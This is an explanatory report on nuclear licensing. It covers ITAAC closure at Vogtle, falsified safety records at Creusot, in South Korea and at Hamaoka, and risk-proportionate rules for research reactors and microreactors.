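The NRC issued the Vogtle licences on 10 February 2012. Each contained a list of ITAAC, most of them from the certified AP1000 design and the rest specific to the site. According to the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*, completing the list must be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the plant matches its licence and the law. The NRC therefore cannot add a test at the end, and the company needs a licence amendment to drop one.

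The eCFR then let Southern Nuclear, which built and runs the plant for Georgia Power and its other owners, go ahead "at its own risk". If a finished wall failed its check, the company would bear the cost. For each completed item, it had to send the NRC a closure notice explaining why the plant met the criterion. The staff reviewed every notice but inspected the physical work for only a sample of items, chosen by ranking. The NRC's August 2012 rule, *Requirements for Maintenance of Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria*, added duties that continue after a notice. If the company later learns something that undermines its conclusion, it must report how it fixed the problem, and the staff can reopen the item.

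The public gets one limited chance to object. The NRC normally announces the intended start of operation 210 days before fuel loading, and anyone affected then has 60 days to request a hearing. They must make an initial showing that the plant has not met or will not meet a criterion, and that the failure would undermine adequate protection. Many items may still be unfinished then. The company must describe its plans for those items, but anyone challenging one must produce evidence that the plant will fail a test that has not yet been run. If the NRC grants a hearing, it can still let the plant operate in the meantime, provided it finds reasonable assurance of adequate protection for that period.

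Finally, under 10 CFR 52.103(g), the NRC must find that the plant meets all the acceptance criteria before the company may load fuel and operate.

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Items completed | 398 | 364 |
| Company announced that it had submitted everything | 29 July 2022 | 21 July 2023 |
| NRC's 52.103(g) finding | 3 August 2022 | 28 July 2023 |

The totals come from Georgia Power's *All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 3* (2022) and *All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 4* (2023). The NRC took only about a week each time because its staff had been reviewing notices for years.

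### One item from start to finish

An AP1000 has two accumulators, its emergency water tanks under gas pressure. Southern Nuclear's *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 2.2.03.08c.i.02* (2022) covers the pipes between these tanks and the Unit 4 reactor vessel. The design commitment is that the passive cooling system will supply water to the reactor during design basis accidents. The test measures how strongly the pipes and valves resist the flow. If *Q* is the flow in gallons per minute, the pressure lost along the way, expressed as a height of water in feet, is

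*h* = *R* × *Q*²

The acceptance criterion requires the resistance, *R*, to be between 1.47 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.83 × 10⁻⁵. At 2,000 gallons a minute, that means a head loss of 59 to 73 feet. Too much resistance would deliver the water too slowly, while too little would empty the tank sooner than the accident analysis assumes. For a given pressure, the flow varies with 1/√*R*, so the acceptable pipe with the least resistance carries only about 12 percent more water than the one with the most.

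Workers partly filled each tank, pressurised it with nitrogen, opened the valve and recorded the level and pressure as the water flowed into the vessel. The flow had to reach at least 1,614 gallons a minute to fully open the one-way valves in the pipe, because a half-open valve would have distorted the result.

| | Tank A | Tank B |
|---|---|---|
| Flow (gallons per minute) | 2,367 | 2,269 |
| Resistance (hundred-thousandths) | 1.63 | 1.72 |
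| Allowed range | 1.47 to 1.83 | 1.47 to 1.83 |

Southern Nuclear adjusted the results for measurement uncertainty and sent its notice on 1 September 2022. The three-page enclosure gave the criterion, the method and the results, and reported that no inspection findings affected the item. The full test records stayed at the plant, where NRC inspectors could examine them.

This is about as good as an ITAAC gets, because it tests the actual pipes against a numerical limit. Others test much less. Some of the AP1000's valves are squib valves, which an explosive charge opens. For one item, described in Southern Nuclear's *Completion of ITAAC 2.1.02.11b.i*, the company had to show that a strong enough electrical signal reached the valve's leads "without stroking the valve" (opening it). Testing only the signal is sensible for a valve that fires only once, but confidence that the charge will open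 it has to come from firing other valves of the same type.

### Steel in the foundation

The first serious mismatch appeared within three months of the licence. The reactor building and neighbouring buildings stand on a single slab of reinforced concrete six feet thick. Each steel bar in the slab must extend far enough into the concrete that it would stretch before it pulled out. In May 2012, NRC inspectors found that some bars in the Unit 3 foundation did not have the anchorage that the licensed design required. The designers had shortened the anchorage by relying on a provision of the concrete code that did not apply there, according to the NRC's *Vogtle Unit 3*. The inspectors rated the safety significance very low because the slab could still perform its function.

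Southern Nuclear at first resisted changing the licence. In *Basemat Reinforcement Design Fully Meets the UFSAR*, a letter of 3 July, it argued that a revised arrangement of the bars met the code and the plant's safety report, so it needed no amendment. Four weeks later it gave up that argument. Southern Nuclear's *Preliminary Amendment Request (PAR)* (2012) accepted that the bottom bars did not meet the code with the specified concrete, and proposed stronger concrete, rated at 5,000 pounds per square inch instead of 4,000. Stronger concrete grips steel better. Under the usual formula, the length a hooked bar needs is inversely proportional to the square root of the concrete's strength:

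√(4,000 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.89

The required length therefore falls by about 11 percent. World Nuclear News reported in *Vogtle milestones* that the NRC accepted the change after the companies tested a batch of the new mix at the site. Georgia Power finished pouring the Unit 3 foundation in March 2013.

So the company made the plant conform partly by changing the specification. That is legitimate if the new specification is safe, and the stronger concrete did solve the engineering problem. It mattered more that the inspectors found the fault while they could still see the steel. A year later the steel was under six feet of concrete, and anyone checking it would have had to rely mainly on drawings and photographs.

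### Cables too close together

Vogtle's safety systems get their power and signals through four independent sets of cables. Builders have to keep the sets apart from one another and from ordinary wiring, so that a single short circuit or fire cannot disable several at once, as the Browns Ferry fire did. The minimum gap inside switchgear cabinets is one inch.

In November and December 2020, Southern Nuclear's staff wrote 57 reports about cables that broke the separation rules. They found many more as they walked through Unit 3, and in March 2021 the company ordered work to stop. The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), the report of a special inspection that summer, describes how the faults built up. Quality control inspectors missed some of them and often had workers fix others as "work in progress" without recording them, so nobody could see the pattern. After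 its own investigation, Southern Nuclear blamed a construction culture in which "standards were not being followed or enforced".

In April 2021, NRC inspectors found a separate group of faults inside 16 cabinets serving the reactor's shutdown switches and main coolant pumps. The company had not planned to look inside cabinets and did not formally extend its search to them until July.

In its final decision, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021), the NRC counted about 600 separation faults in 22 systems. It issued two "white" findings, which indicate low to moderate safety significance. Southern Nuclear had argued that this was one failure, not two, and that a probabilistic risk assessment showed very little risk from the cabinets. It also said that only 7 percent of the installed cable routes were faulty. The NRC replied that this figure left out faults found later, and others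 in the cables' supports. The agency partly agreed about the cabinets. Its standard screening method had suggested a more serious "yellow" finding, but the method assumed that the equipment had already failed, when the bad spacing only exposed it to damage if another cable failed. The NRC would not lower the finding to "green", partly because the company's treatment of common-cause failure was too uncertain. This is reasonable, since the spacing is meant to prevent common-cause failure.

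Southern Nuclear retrained its electricians and inspectors, then checked the reactor's buildings room by room, moving cables or fitting separators where needed. The NRC closed both findings in early 2022. On 21 June 2022, six weeks before the 52.103(g) finding, NRC inspectors recorded spacing faults at four more valves, this time of very low significance.

People found these problems by walking around with the drawings, not through the ITAAC for cable separation. But the ITAAC gave the NRC a clear legal reason to keep fuel out of the reactor until the company had corrected the cables, and gave the company a strong reason to search thoroughly.

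### Criticisms of the process

Some items are badly worded. For several Vogtle buildings, the criterion was that "a report exists and concludes" that the structure conforms to the approved design. A company could meet the literal wording just by writing the report. The NRC read it more strictly, and treated the short anchorage in the foundation as a threat to those items long before any report was due. Still, Justice Douglas's worry about money already spent applies here too, because the wording leaves more to judgement than a number does. An official can more easily be generous about whether a building "conforms" than about whether 1.72 is less than 1.83.

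The two sides also disagreed about ordinary words. NRC staff once planned to reject a notice on the reactor vessel's pressure test because the test had to cover the system as installed. Southern Nuclear replied that it already agreed that "test" meant a test of components in their final location, and that it could not tell what the objection was.

The list was also longer than it needed to be. *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Roberts, the plant's ITAAC manager, reports that Unit 3 had 875 items when the NRC issued its licence and that amendments later cut that to 398. Merging two items does not necessarily remove a physical check, but a cut of more than half suggests that much of the original paperwork added little.

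A more serious worry is that paperwork can replace inspection. The NRC based its findings on the company's notices and on its own inspections, and the company's records were sometimes wrong. Southern Nuclear's quality control staff had approved at least 26 packages of work that still contained spacing or support faults. In another case, the NRC found that the Unit 3 battery racks did not match the approved design, which invalidated the ITAAC inspection meant to confirm that they did. A deliberately falsified record would be harder to catch than these mistakes.

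The NRC can answer that it did far more than read letters. Roberts puts its inspection effort at 143,000 hours for the two units by mid-2022, or about 70 years of full-time work for one person. The protection a sample gives depends on how many items are faulty. As an invented example, if inspectors checked 100 of 398 items at random and ten were faulty, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, which should lead them to look for the others. If only one were faulty, the chance would be 25 percent. Choosing the most important items improves the odds of finding the faults that matter most, but a sample is still much better at detecting widespread carelessness than a single mistake.

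The industry's main complaint is about small changes. The NRC approved 215 amendments, exemptions and similar requests for Vogtle between 2012 and 2022, roughly one every two and a half weeks. Some concerned construction tolerances measured in inches. Before work on the foundation could start, the company had to ask for a wider tolerance because the layer of concrete beneath it was not level enough. NC WARN's *Vogtle nuclear construction faces additional delay based on miscalculations in foundation concrete* (2012) said the allowed variation would rise from one inch to four. NC WARN, which opposed the project, saw this as evidence of poor preparation. In a later case, a survey found part of one wall outside its thickness tolerance. BREDL, a regional environmental group, objected to the resulting amendment, arguing that a wall's thickness affects how much radiation it stops.

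NEI wants a faster route for changes with minimal safety significance. The NRC has conceded that it could be more efficient and could have been clearer about which design details a company may not change without permission. But in its *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*, it denied that its work had delayed construction unnecessarily. The NRC was judging its own performance, but the two departures offer it some support. Southern Nuclear spent part of the summer arguing that the foundation steel needed no amendment, and the cable repairs were necessary regardless of the paperwork. The NRC also had a procedure for telling a company within days whether it objected to work going ahead while an amendment was pending. NEI still has a good case for the smallest changes, provided that somebody competent decides which ones are small, since an inch less between two cables can matter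 even if an inch of extra concrete under a slab may not.

### What ITAAC do not test

The accumulator test showed that the resistance of the Unit 4 pipes was within the allowed range. The accident analysis and the AP600 and AP1000 test rigs, not this test, are the basis for concluding that a plant with that resistance would keep its core cool after a pipe break. If the range were wrong, both units could pass every check and share the same flaw.

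The NRC does not reopen such questions at this stage. When it licensed the Vogtle units, it treated the issues it had settled in certifying the AP1000 as closed, and a later hearing on ITAAC can consider only whether the plant meets the criteria. This makes sense if the earlier review was sound, since a company could hardly finance a plant whose basic design could be challenged until the day it loaded fuel. The NRC can still order changes through a separate process if it later discovers a real danger, but the ITAAC are unlikely to reveal one.

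ITAAC also don't cover how the plant will age. They could not have prevented the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, for example. Once the NRC makes its finding, they stop being legal requirements, and the NRC relies instead on technical specifications, maintenance rules and resident inspectors.

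## Falsified safety records: from Creusot to Hamaoka

At Vogtle, NRC inspectors could see that cables were too close together. The regulator relies on test records for properties that inspectors cannot see, such as how much carbon is in the steel of the reactor vessel or whether a cable would still carry a signal after an hour in hot steam. Most of the people who write these records work for the applicant or its suppliers, who lose money when a part fails a test.

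### US rules against false evidence

Appendix B to Part 50, which the AEC adopted in 1970, sets 18 quality assurance criteria for safety-related work. A company must have somebody other than the designer check each design, buy only from suppliers it has evaluated, trace parts to their paperwork and audit the whole system. Its quality staff must be independent enough from cost and schedule to report problems. The company can delegate the work to contractors but stays responsible for it. These criteria are good at catching mistakes but weaker against people who agree to hide something, because the checks mostly consist of colleagues and suppliers reading one another's records.

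10 CFR 50.9 requires information that an applicant or licensee gives the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Completeness matters because a company can mislead a regulator by submitting accurate figures and omitting others.

Part 21 extends the duty to suppliers. A valve maker that discovers a possible defect normally has 60 days to evaluate it. If the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, a responsible officer must notify the NRC within two days of learning this, so that other plants with the same valve hear about it. 10 CFR 50.5 prohibits deliberate misconduct by individuals, including contractors' employees. The NRC can ban offenders from nuclear work. Lying to a federal agency is also a crime, which is why FirstEnergy risked prosecution over Davis-Besse.

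France, South Korea and Japan had similar quality systems when the following cases happened.

### The barred files at Creusot

The Creusot forge in Burgundy makes very large steel parts for reactors. When an ingot of many tonnes solidifies, carbon collects near the top. Too much carbon makes steel more brittle, so the forge has to cut off enough of the top before shaping the part.

In late 2014, tests for the new Flamanville 3 reactor found about 0.30 percent carbon in steel that should have had no more than 0.22 percent. The lowest result in an impact test was 36 joules, below the required 60. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, told Areva, which owned the Creusot forge, to review the forge's past work, then rejected the first review as too limited. In spring 2016 Areva reported irregularities in the files of about 400 parts, some made as early as 1965. About 50 of the parts were in French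 reactors. Staff had changed or left out manufacturing details and test results in the files that customers saw, and had marked many of the forge's internal files with two bars in the corner.

The most serious irregularity concerned a steam generator at Fessenheim 2. The forge had not cut enough off the ingot and had concealed this in the file. ASN suspended the part's certificate in July 2016 and allowed the reactor to restart in March 2018, after tests and calculations showed that the steel was tough enough. The shutdown lasted about 21 months. By a rough calculation, an 880-megawatt reactor running three-quarters of the time would have produced 10 terawatt-hours in that period, worth some €400 million at €40 a megawatt-hour. EDF, which runs the French reactors, judged nearly all the other irregularities harmless but had to review the files for its whole fleet.

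### Forged certificates in South Korea

In November 2012 the South Korean government announced that eight suppliers had forged 60 quality certificates, covering 7,682 parts they had sold since 2003. Most were ordinary items such as fuses, switches and cooling fans. The state-owned operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), had installed more than 5,000 of the parts, mainly in two reactors at Yeonggwang, and shut down both reactors to replace the parts. The investigation began with a tip from an outsider.

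A worse case was exposed in 2013, after an anonymous tip to the nuclear regulator. Cables that carry signals to safety equipment have to keep working in the heat, steam and radiation of a loss-of-coolant accident. Samples had failed the test for those conditions, and a Korean testing firm had altered the report to show that they passed. Investigators could prove this because a Canadian laboratory that had done some of the testing still had the original results.

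The regulator stopped two reactors and kept a third from restarting after maintenance. All three restarted in January 2014 with new cables. In October 2013, cables from the same manufacturer failed new tests at two unfinished reactors, which delayed both reactors by more than a year. The three idle reactors would have generated about 15 terawatt-hours in seven months. If gas-fired power cost 10 US cents more per kilowatt-hour, replacing that output added around $1.5 billion in costs.

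Investigators then checked about 22,000 certificates for 20 operating reactors and found 277 forgeries, or roughly one in 80. By October 2013 prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former president of KHNP, whom a court later jailed for taking bribes.

### Choosing the earthquake at Hamaoka

Hamaoka, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, is the utility Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant. It stands above the Nankai Trough, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and Chubu shut it down in 2011 at the government's request. To restart Units 3 and 4, the company had to show Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that the reactors met the rules written after Fukushima.

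Much depended on the standard ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. In September 2023 the NRA approved Chubu's figure of 1,200 gal, according to TerraDaily. One gal is one centimetre per second squared, so 1,200 gal is about 1.2 times the acceleration due to gravity.

Engineers estimate the shaking by simulating how a fault breaks. They vary the break randomly, so each run produces a different seismic wave. In January 2019 Chubu Electric told the NRA that it calculated 20 waves for each case and used the one closest to their average. *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書*, the company's interim report to the government in March 2026, describes what its staff actually did.

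From 2012 at the latest, Chubu Electric had contractors calculate many sets of 20 seismic waves, for example 100 sets, and picked the set whose representative wave it preferred (Method 1). From 2018, it also picked a wave from all the sets together, then chose 19 others so that the first wave would be the closest to the average of the 20 (Method 2).

As an invented example, suppose the strengths of the simulated waves follow a normal distribution with an average of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 200 gal.

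| How the company selects the wave | Typical result |
|---|---|
| One set of 20, wave closest to the average | 1,000 gal |
| Method 1: lowest representative wave from 100 sets | 890 gal |
| Method 2: 100th weakest of 2,000 waves, with 19 others chosen to suit | 670 gal |

The average of 20 waves has a standard deviation of 200 ÷ √20, or about 45 gal, and the lowest of 100 such averages is typically 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, at about 890 gal. Method 2 can go much lower because it uses the spread of single waves. The 100th weakest of 2,000 is 1.645 standard deviations below the average, or 1,000 − 1.645 × 200 ≈ 670 gal. In every row, the chosen wave is the closest to the average of its set of 20, so a regulator who looked only at those 20 would find nothing wrong. Method 1 is much like repeating a set of 59 cooling calculations until one set passes.

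In some cases, Chubu's staff entered about 2,000 waves in a spreadsheet, extracted those that fitted within the shaking they had already adopted for the design, and chose from these rather than simply taking the weakest. In others, they asked the engineers responsible for the plant's earthquake resistance to check the wave before they adopted it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRA's inspectors later found the staff had usually had more than 1,000 waves to choose from, and sometimes nearly 30,000.

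Method 2 began after the NRA made the review stricter. In May 2018 the NRA told Chubu to analyse an earthquake on a fault close to the site, and to assume that faults near the plant could break at shallower depths than the 8 kilometres it had proposed. Chubu settled on 5 kilometres. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, guesses that the company wanted to avoid greatly exceeding 1,200 gal. Kamisawa wrote for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), which campaigns against nuclear power, but Chubu's own account of the spreadsheet supports the guess.

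Nobody has yet established how much difference the selection made. Chubu said in March that it had not confirmed what a proper calculation would give, so 1,200 gal may be far too low or nearly right.

Quality assurance should have prevented this, but Chubu treated the ground motion as a design input and so did not apply its design controls to the calculation. It had no written plan for the work and instructed contractors in meetings and emails. A few people in one department reviewed the choice of waves without recording their reasons. From August 2018, others in the department objected several times that the documents for the NRA did not describe the real method, but the company did not change them. Senior management also dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

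The NRA received a tip in February 2025 and began questioning Chubu in May. For five months the company's engineers explained their method in meetings. At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, the NRA asked to see the contractors' original reports. Less than four weeks later, the department told Chubu's compliance office that the reports revealed Method 1 and that it could not reasonably explain this. Chubu disclosed this to the NRA in December and to the public on 5 January 2026, and the NRA suspended the review. NRA inspectors found that the misconduct had continued during the questioning and affected 69 of the 225 cases under investigation, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

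In September, a committee of outside lawyers reported improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The other 17 cases had too few documents to judge. Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew both applications. It expects a special loss of about 380 billion yen, roughly $2.5 billion, and its largest ever annual net loss, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026).

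The NRA is therefore no longer reviewing a restart, although Chubu says it will apply again after reforming itself. On 26 November, Chubu gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). The NRA had not announced a penalty by 1 December. *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (Zhang, 2026) cites Japanese media reports, based on unnamed sources, that the NRA's secretariat had put the violation in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely by the end of the year.

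### How the cases came to light

| | Creusot | South Korea | Hamaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known misconduct | 1965 | 2003 | 2012 or before |
| Discovery | 2016 | 2012 and 2013 | 2025 |
| What led to it | A review the regulator demanded after bad test results | Tips to the operator and the regulator | A tip to the regulator |
| Probable motive | To avoid scrapping expensive parts or delivering them late | To win sales without passing costly tests | To restart the reactors sooner |

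Routine audits did not expose any of these cases, although auditors had visited the companies for years. FirstEnergy's false account of its inspections at Davis-Besse came to light only after workers found the hole in the reactor vessel head. The other three cases are too few to show which ways of discovering falsification work best, and nobody knows how many falsifications remain hidden. But in both South Korea and Japan, the key information came from someone who already knew where to look.

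The motives for falsification differ, which affects how to prevent it. Some Korean suppliers gained directly from selling parts they had not properly tested, so fines and prison sentences may deter others. At Hamaoka, the outside committee did not link the president or chairman directly to the manipulation. But it found that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the licensing team for delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Such pressure may lead staff to falsify data without being told to.

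### Forged and selective evidence

A forged certificate usually contradicts another record. The Canadian laboratory had the real cable results, and Creusot had its barred files. A regulator can therefore catch forgers by asking the laboratory named on the certificate for its own copy. If one certificate in 80 is false, as in South Korea, checking 100 at random gives about a 72 percent chance of finding at least one forgery:

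1 − (79/80)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.72

When an applicant submits evidence selectively, every document may still be genuine. The waves that Chubu submitted came from real calculations, and repeating those calculations would have produced the same waves. The evidence of misconduct was in the waves Chubu left out, which the contractors' reports on Method 1 did not include. By March, Chubu still could not tell from the documents which method its staff had used in 77 of the 225 cases.

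Selection is also hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering judgement. In 31 cases, Chubu's staff reused the random numbers from a related earthquake model so that the two results would be comparable, which can be a good reason. Analysts in any field discard faulty runs and choose between models, and the test is whether they disclose those choices. If Chubu had told the NRA that it had calculated 2,000 waves and preferred the one it submitted, the NRA could have asked why. Instead, the company described a neutral procedure that it had not followed, which made the genuine waves misleading.

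### When the parts turn out to be sound

Re-testing often goes well for the company. The steel at Fessenheim 2 was tough enough, and KHNP had not traced any accident to the fuses and switches. Companies sometimes infer from results like these that the falsification was only a paperwork problem.

Forging certificates can reduce safety even when most of the parts pass later tests. Suppose 95 percent of a supplier's fuses are sound and an honest test would reject nearly all the others. If the supplier forges the certificates instead, about one fuse in 20 will be faulty. The supplier can then cite the 19 that pass a later test, even though the honest test was meant to find the faulty one.

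Years of normal service are also little evidence that such parts would work in an accident. The Korean cables could have carried signals for decades and still failed in the steam from a broken pipe. The same cables may serve several backup systems, so a false report can conceal the risk of a common-cause failure.

New tests can replace the lost evidence if they cover the same properties under the same conditions, which is difficult when testing would destroy the part. At Flamanville, Areva cut up similar forgings to learn about the steel in the reactor vessel, and ASN accepted the vessel in 2017. But ASN required EDF to replace the lid later, because EDF had not shown that it could inspect the lid adequately during operation. An applicant that runs new tests has made a new demonstration, and good results do not make the old records, or the hundreds of others the same people may have written,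 more believable.

### Remedies

Independent testing, which the NRC used for the AP600, is the most direct remedy. It is expensive for steel and cables, so regulators can test only samples, but recalculating seismic waves costs much less. *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Akahata, reports that the NRA declined when a member of parliament asked it on 24 November to run its own analysis to prevent another Hamaoka. That refusal is hard to justify after the NRA spent years reviewing waves that Chubu had picked.

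CNIC wants applicants to submit and publish their primary data, make each calculation traceable and name the people who did it. Its *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion for Hamaoka* (2026) argues that the NRA could not detect manipulated applications because it saw only processed results. Events in autumn 2025 support this, since a single request for original reports achieved more than months of meetings. But raw data help less if the company has already discarded the runs it disliked. A simple extra defence for random simulations is to have the regulator choose the random numbers, or the applicant register them before running the program. Either would have blocked both of Chubu's methods, as long as the applicant also had to report every run.

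CNIC also reports that in January the NRA had no plans to extend its investigation to other utilities. The agency's reasons were that operators bear the main responsibility for safety and that its inspections had shown no decline in safety culture at other utilities, though they had not shown one at Chubu either.

Hamaoka also shows the limits of internal reporting. Staff objected for years without effect, and the tip to the NRA succeeded because it led people outside Chubu to ask for documents. US law forbids nuclear employers to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns, and ASN opened its own reporting portal in 2018. These measures are inexpensive, but they work only if somebody inside knows about the problem and thinks it is wrong. They help less when a whole team has come to regard selection as normal.

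The remaining remedy is to have someone other than the applicant pay the inspector. The Korean testing firm depended on business from the companies whose products it tested. Esther Duflo and three other economists tried a different arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For randomly chosen factories, they assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

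The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the money mattered. Who chooses the inspector may matter more. US applicants pay hourly fees for the NRC's reviews, but they cannot choose a more lenient regulator.

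## Licensing in proportion to hazard: research reactors and microreactors

Independent tests, a documented search for possible accidents and full quality assurance can cost almost as much for a small reactor as for a large one. A university with a 1-megawatt reactor could never afford the safety demonstration that Westinghouse made for the AP600. US law does not require the university to make such a demonstration, because its reactor can do much less harm.

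### One broken fuel element

Section 104c of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to impose on research reactors "only such minimum amount of regulation" as will protect the public and still allow varied research. The NRC licenses about 30 research and test reactors, mostly at universities, and the largest produces 20 megawatts of heat. The Energy Department runs some larger ones, which do not need an NRC licence.

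The operator of a research reactor usually builds its safety case around one bounding accident, the maximum hypothetical accident, which should release more radioactive material than any accident that could really happen. Many campuses have a TRIGA, a pool reactor that General Atomics has sold since the late 1950s. Its bounding accident is normally a split in the cladding of a single fuel element in open air. Since January 2025, the NRC has limited the calculated public dose from the accident to 1 rem, somewhat more than the average American receives in a year from all sources.

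The fuel's properties make it reasonable to assume that only one element breaks. TRIGA fuel contains zirconium hydride, so much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is inside the fuel. When the fuel gets hotter, the hydrogen atoms vibrate harder and speed up passing neutrons, which makes those neutrons less likely to cause fission. Each extra degree Celsius lowers the reactivity, the fractional surplus of neutrons from one generation to the next, by about 0.0001.

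Operators can test this by firing a control rod out of the core with compressed air. Suppose that adds 0.021 to the reactivity. About 0.007 of the neutrons from fission emerge late, so only the remaining 0.014 drives the very fast rise in power. The power peaks when the fuel has warmed by 140 °C, which cancels the 0.014. The fuel then gains about as much heat again while the power falls:

2 × (0.021 − 0.007) ÷ 0.0001 = 280 °C

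When a TRIGA reactor is pulsed, its power briefly passes 1,000 megawatts and drops again within a few hundredths of a second, without anyone intervening. The hottest fuel may warm twice as much as the average but still stays well below its limit of about 1,150 °C. Universities have run this test thousands of times, whereas no power company has ever deliberately broken its reactor's largest pipe as a test. A 1-megawatt TRIGA also gives off so little decay heat that air can generally cool the fuel if the pool drains.

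Analyzing a bounding accident sets an upper limit on the estimated consequences but does not show that the reactor is well run. In February 2021, a fuel element partly melted in the 20-megawatt reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Maryland because workers had not latched it in place. The institute's bounding accident was the complete melting of one element, so its analysis covered the event. Nobody outside the site could have received a radiation dose as high as one millirem. But the NRC found serious failures in training and procedures, and the reactor stayed shut for two years.

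### Why dose does not follow power alone

A reactor's stock of short-lived fission products depends on its recent power, while long-lived ones build up with the total energy it has produced. These are rough calculations:

| | 1-megawatt research reactor | 3,000-megawatt power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 (half-life 8 days), running continuously | 25,000 curies | 75 million curies |
| Caesium-137 (half-life 30 years) | 3,300 curies after 1,000 megawatt-days | 8 million curies after 2.4 million megawatt-days |

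Most university reactors run for only part of the week, so they hold less iodine than this. The dose to a neighbour then depends on several other things:

dose = inventory × fraction that escapes × dilution in the air × dose per curie inhaled

Even a 1-megawatt reactor can be dangerous. If all 25,000 curies of its iodine escaped near the ground on a still night, a person half a mile downwind could inhale a dose of roughly 140 rem. To keep that dose below 1 rem, the reactor must hold back more than 99 percent of its iodine. A 3,000-megawatt reactor would have to hold back all but about one part in 17,000 to stay below even 25 rem, the limit for power reactors. The applicant for the small reactor can therefore make a much weaker claim about containing iodine, which takes less evidence to support.

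The TRIGA analysis uses a retention figure far above 99 percent. The hottest of 80 fuel elements might contain 600 curies of iodine, and tests suggest that only about 15 parts per million of it leave the fuel at normal temperatures. That gives a release of about 0.01 curies and a dose of around a millirem 50 metres away.

People may be 50 metres from a campus reactor, compared with about 800 metres from a power station. For the same release, the concentration in the air is typically 60 to 250 times higher at one-sixteenth of the distance. This offsets much of the advantage of the campus reactor's core containing only 1/3,000 as much iodine.

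### Hermes

Kairos Power's Hermes reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, falls between a campus reactor and a power station. Kairos designed it to produce 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity. Molten fluoride salt cools the core at low pressure. The fuel is in TRISO particles, which are uranium grains about the size of poppy seeds with several coatings that retain fission products. In December 2023 the NRC granted Hermes a construction permit, the agency's first in more than 50 years for a reactor not cooled by water.

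The NRC classifies a research reactor above 10 megawatts as a testing facility. The developer must then go through the advisory committee's review and a mandatory hearing, and the reference dose for accidents is 25 rem instead of 1. The dose limit is therefore looser for the more dangerous reactor, but the developer has to prove much more to meet it.

Kairos also used a maximum hypothetical accident. It assumed that the fuel, salt and graphite were hotter than in any accident it expected, and calculated what would escape. The design relies on the particle coatings and the salt in place of a conventional airtight containment, so the safety case depends heavily on how well the fuel is made. Kairos plans to run Hermes for only four years, so it has less to show about long-term corrosion. The testing rule for new commercial designs, 10 CFR 50.43(e), does not apply to Hermes, which is partly meant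 to collect the data a commercial successor will need.

### Parts 53 and 57

The NRC has now written this proportionality into rules for commercial reactors. Part 53, which it published in March 2026, is in force, and companies can choose it instead of Parts 50 and 52. Part 57, which the NRC announced on 24 April and published on 1 May, was still a proposal in early December.

| | Part 53 | Part 57 |
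|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any commercial nuclear plant | Reactors that pass the entry tests, whatever their power |
| Accident limits | 25 rem at the site boundary in a design basis accident | A cap on off-site accident dose and a cap on fuel inventory, both as conditions of entry |
| Main thing it drops | Numerical limits written for water-cooled reactors | The assumption that each reactor is a separate project |
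| Examples of what it keeps | Design basis accidents, layers of defence, proof that safety features work | Operator licensing, fitness-for-duty rules, enforcement |

A dose of 25 rem adds about a 1 in 80 chance of a fatal cancer, according to the standard risk estimate. The NRC uses this dose to evaluate reactor designs but does not regard it as acceptable.

Part 53 sorts accidents by expected frequency, and the definitions in eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) add a middle class of equipment. A component that is not safety-related may still be "safety-significant", for example because a layer of defence depends on it. It then needs some special treatment, but not the strictest. The relief valve at Three Mile Island, which fell outside the top class because another valve backed it up, could belong to this middle class.

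Part 57 is meant for companies that want to build hundreds of identical reactors. Part 53 does not suit them because it still treats licensing as specific to each project, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists six design attributes that an applicant must show in addition to the two caps: control of the chain reaction, heat removal, retention of fission products, shielding, control of routine releases, and security built into the design.

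The NRC also asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation and on general licences, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). A general licence gives permission in advance to everyone who meets set conditions. Part 57 would save an estimated $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, according to Human Progress, a website that promotes evidence of progress. The savings presumably depend on how many of these reactors are built.

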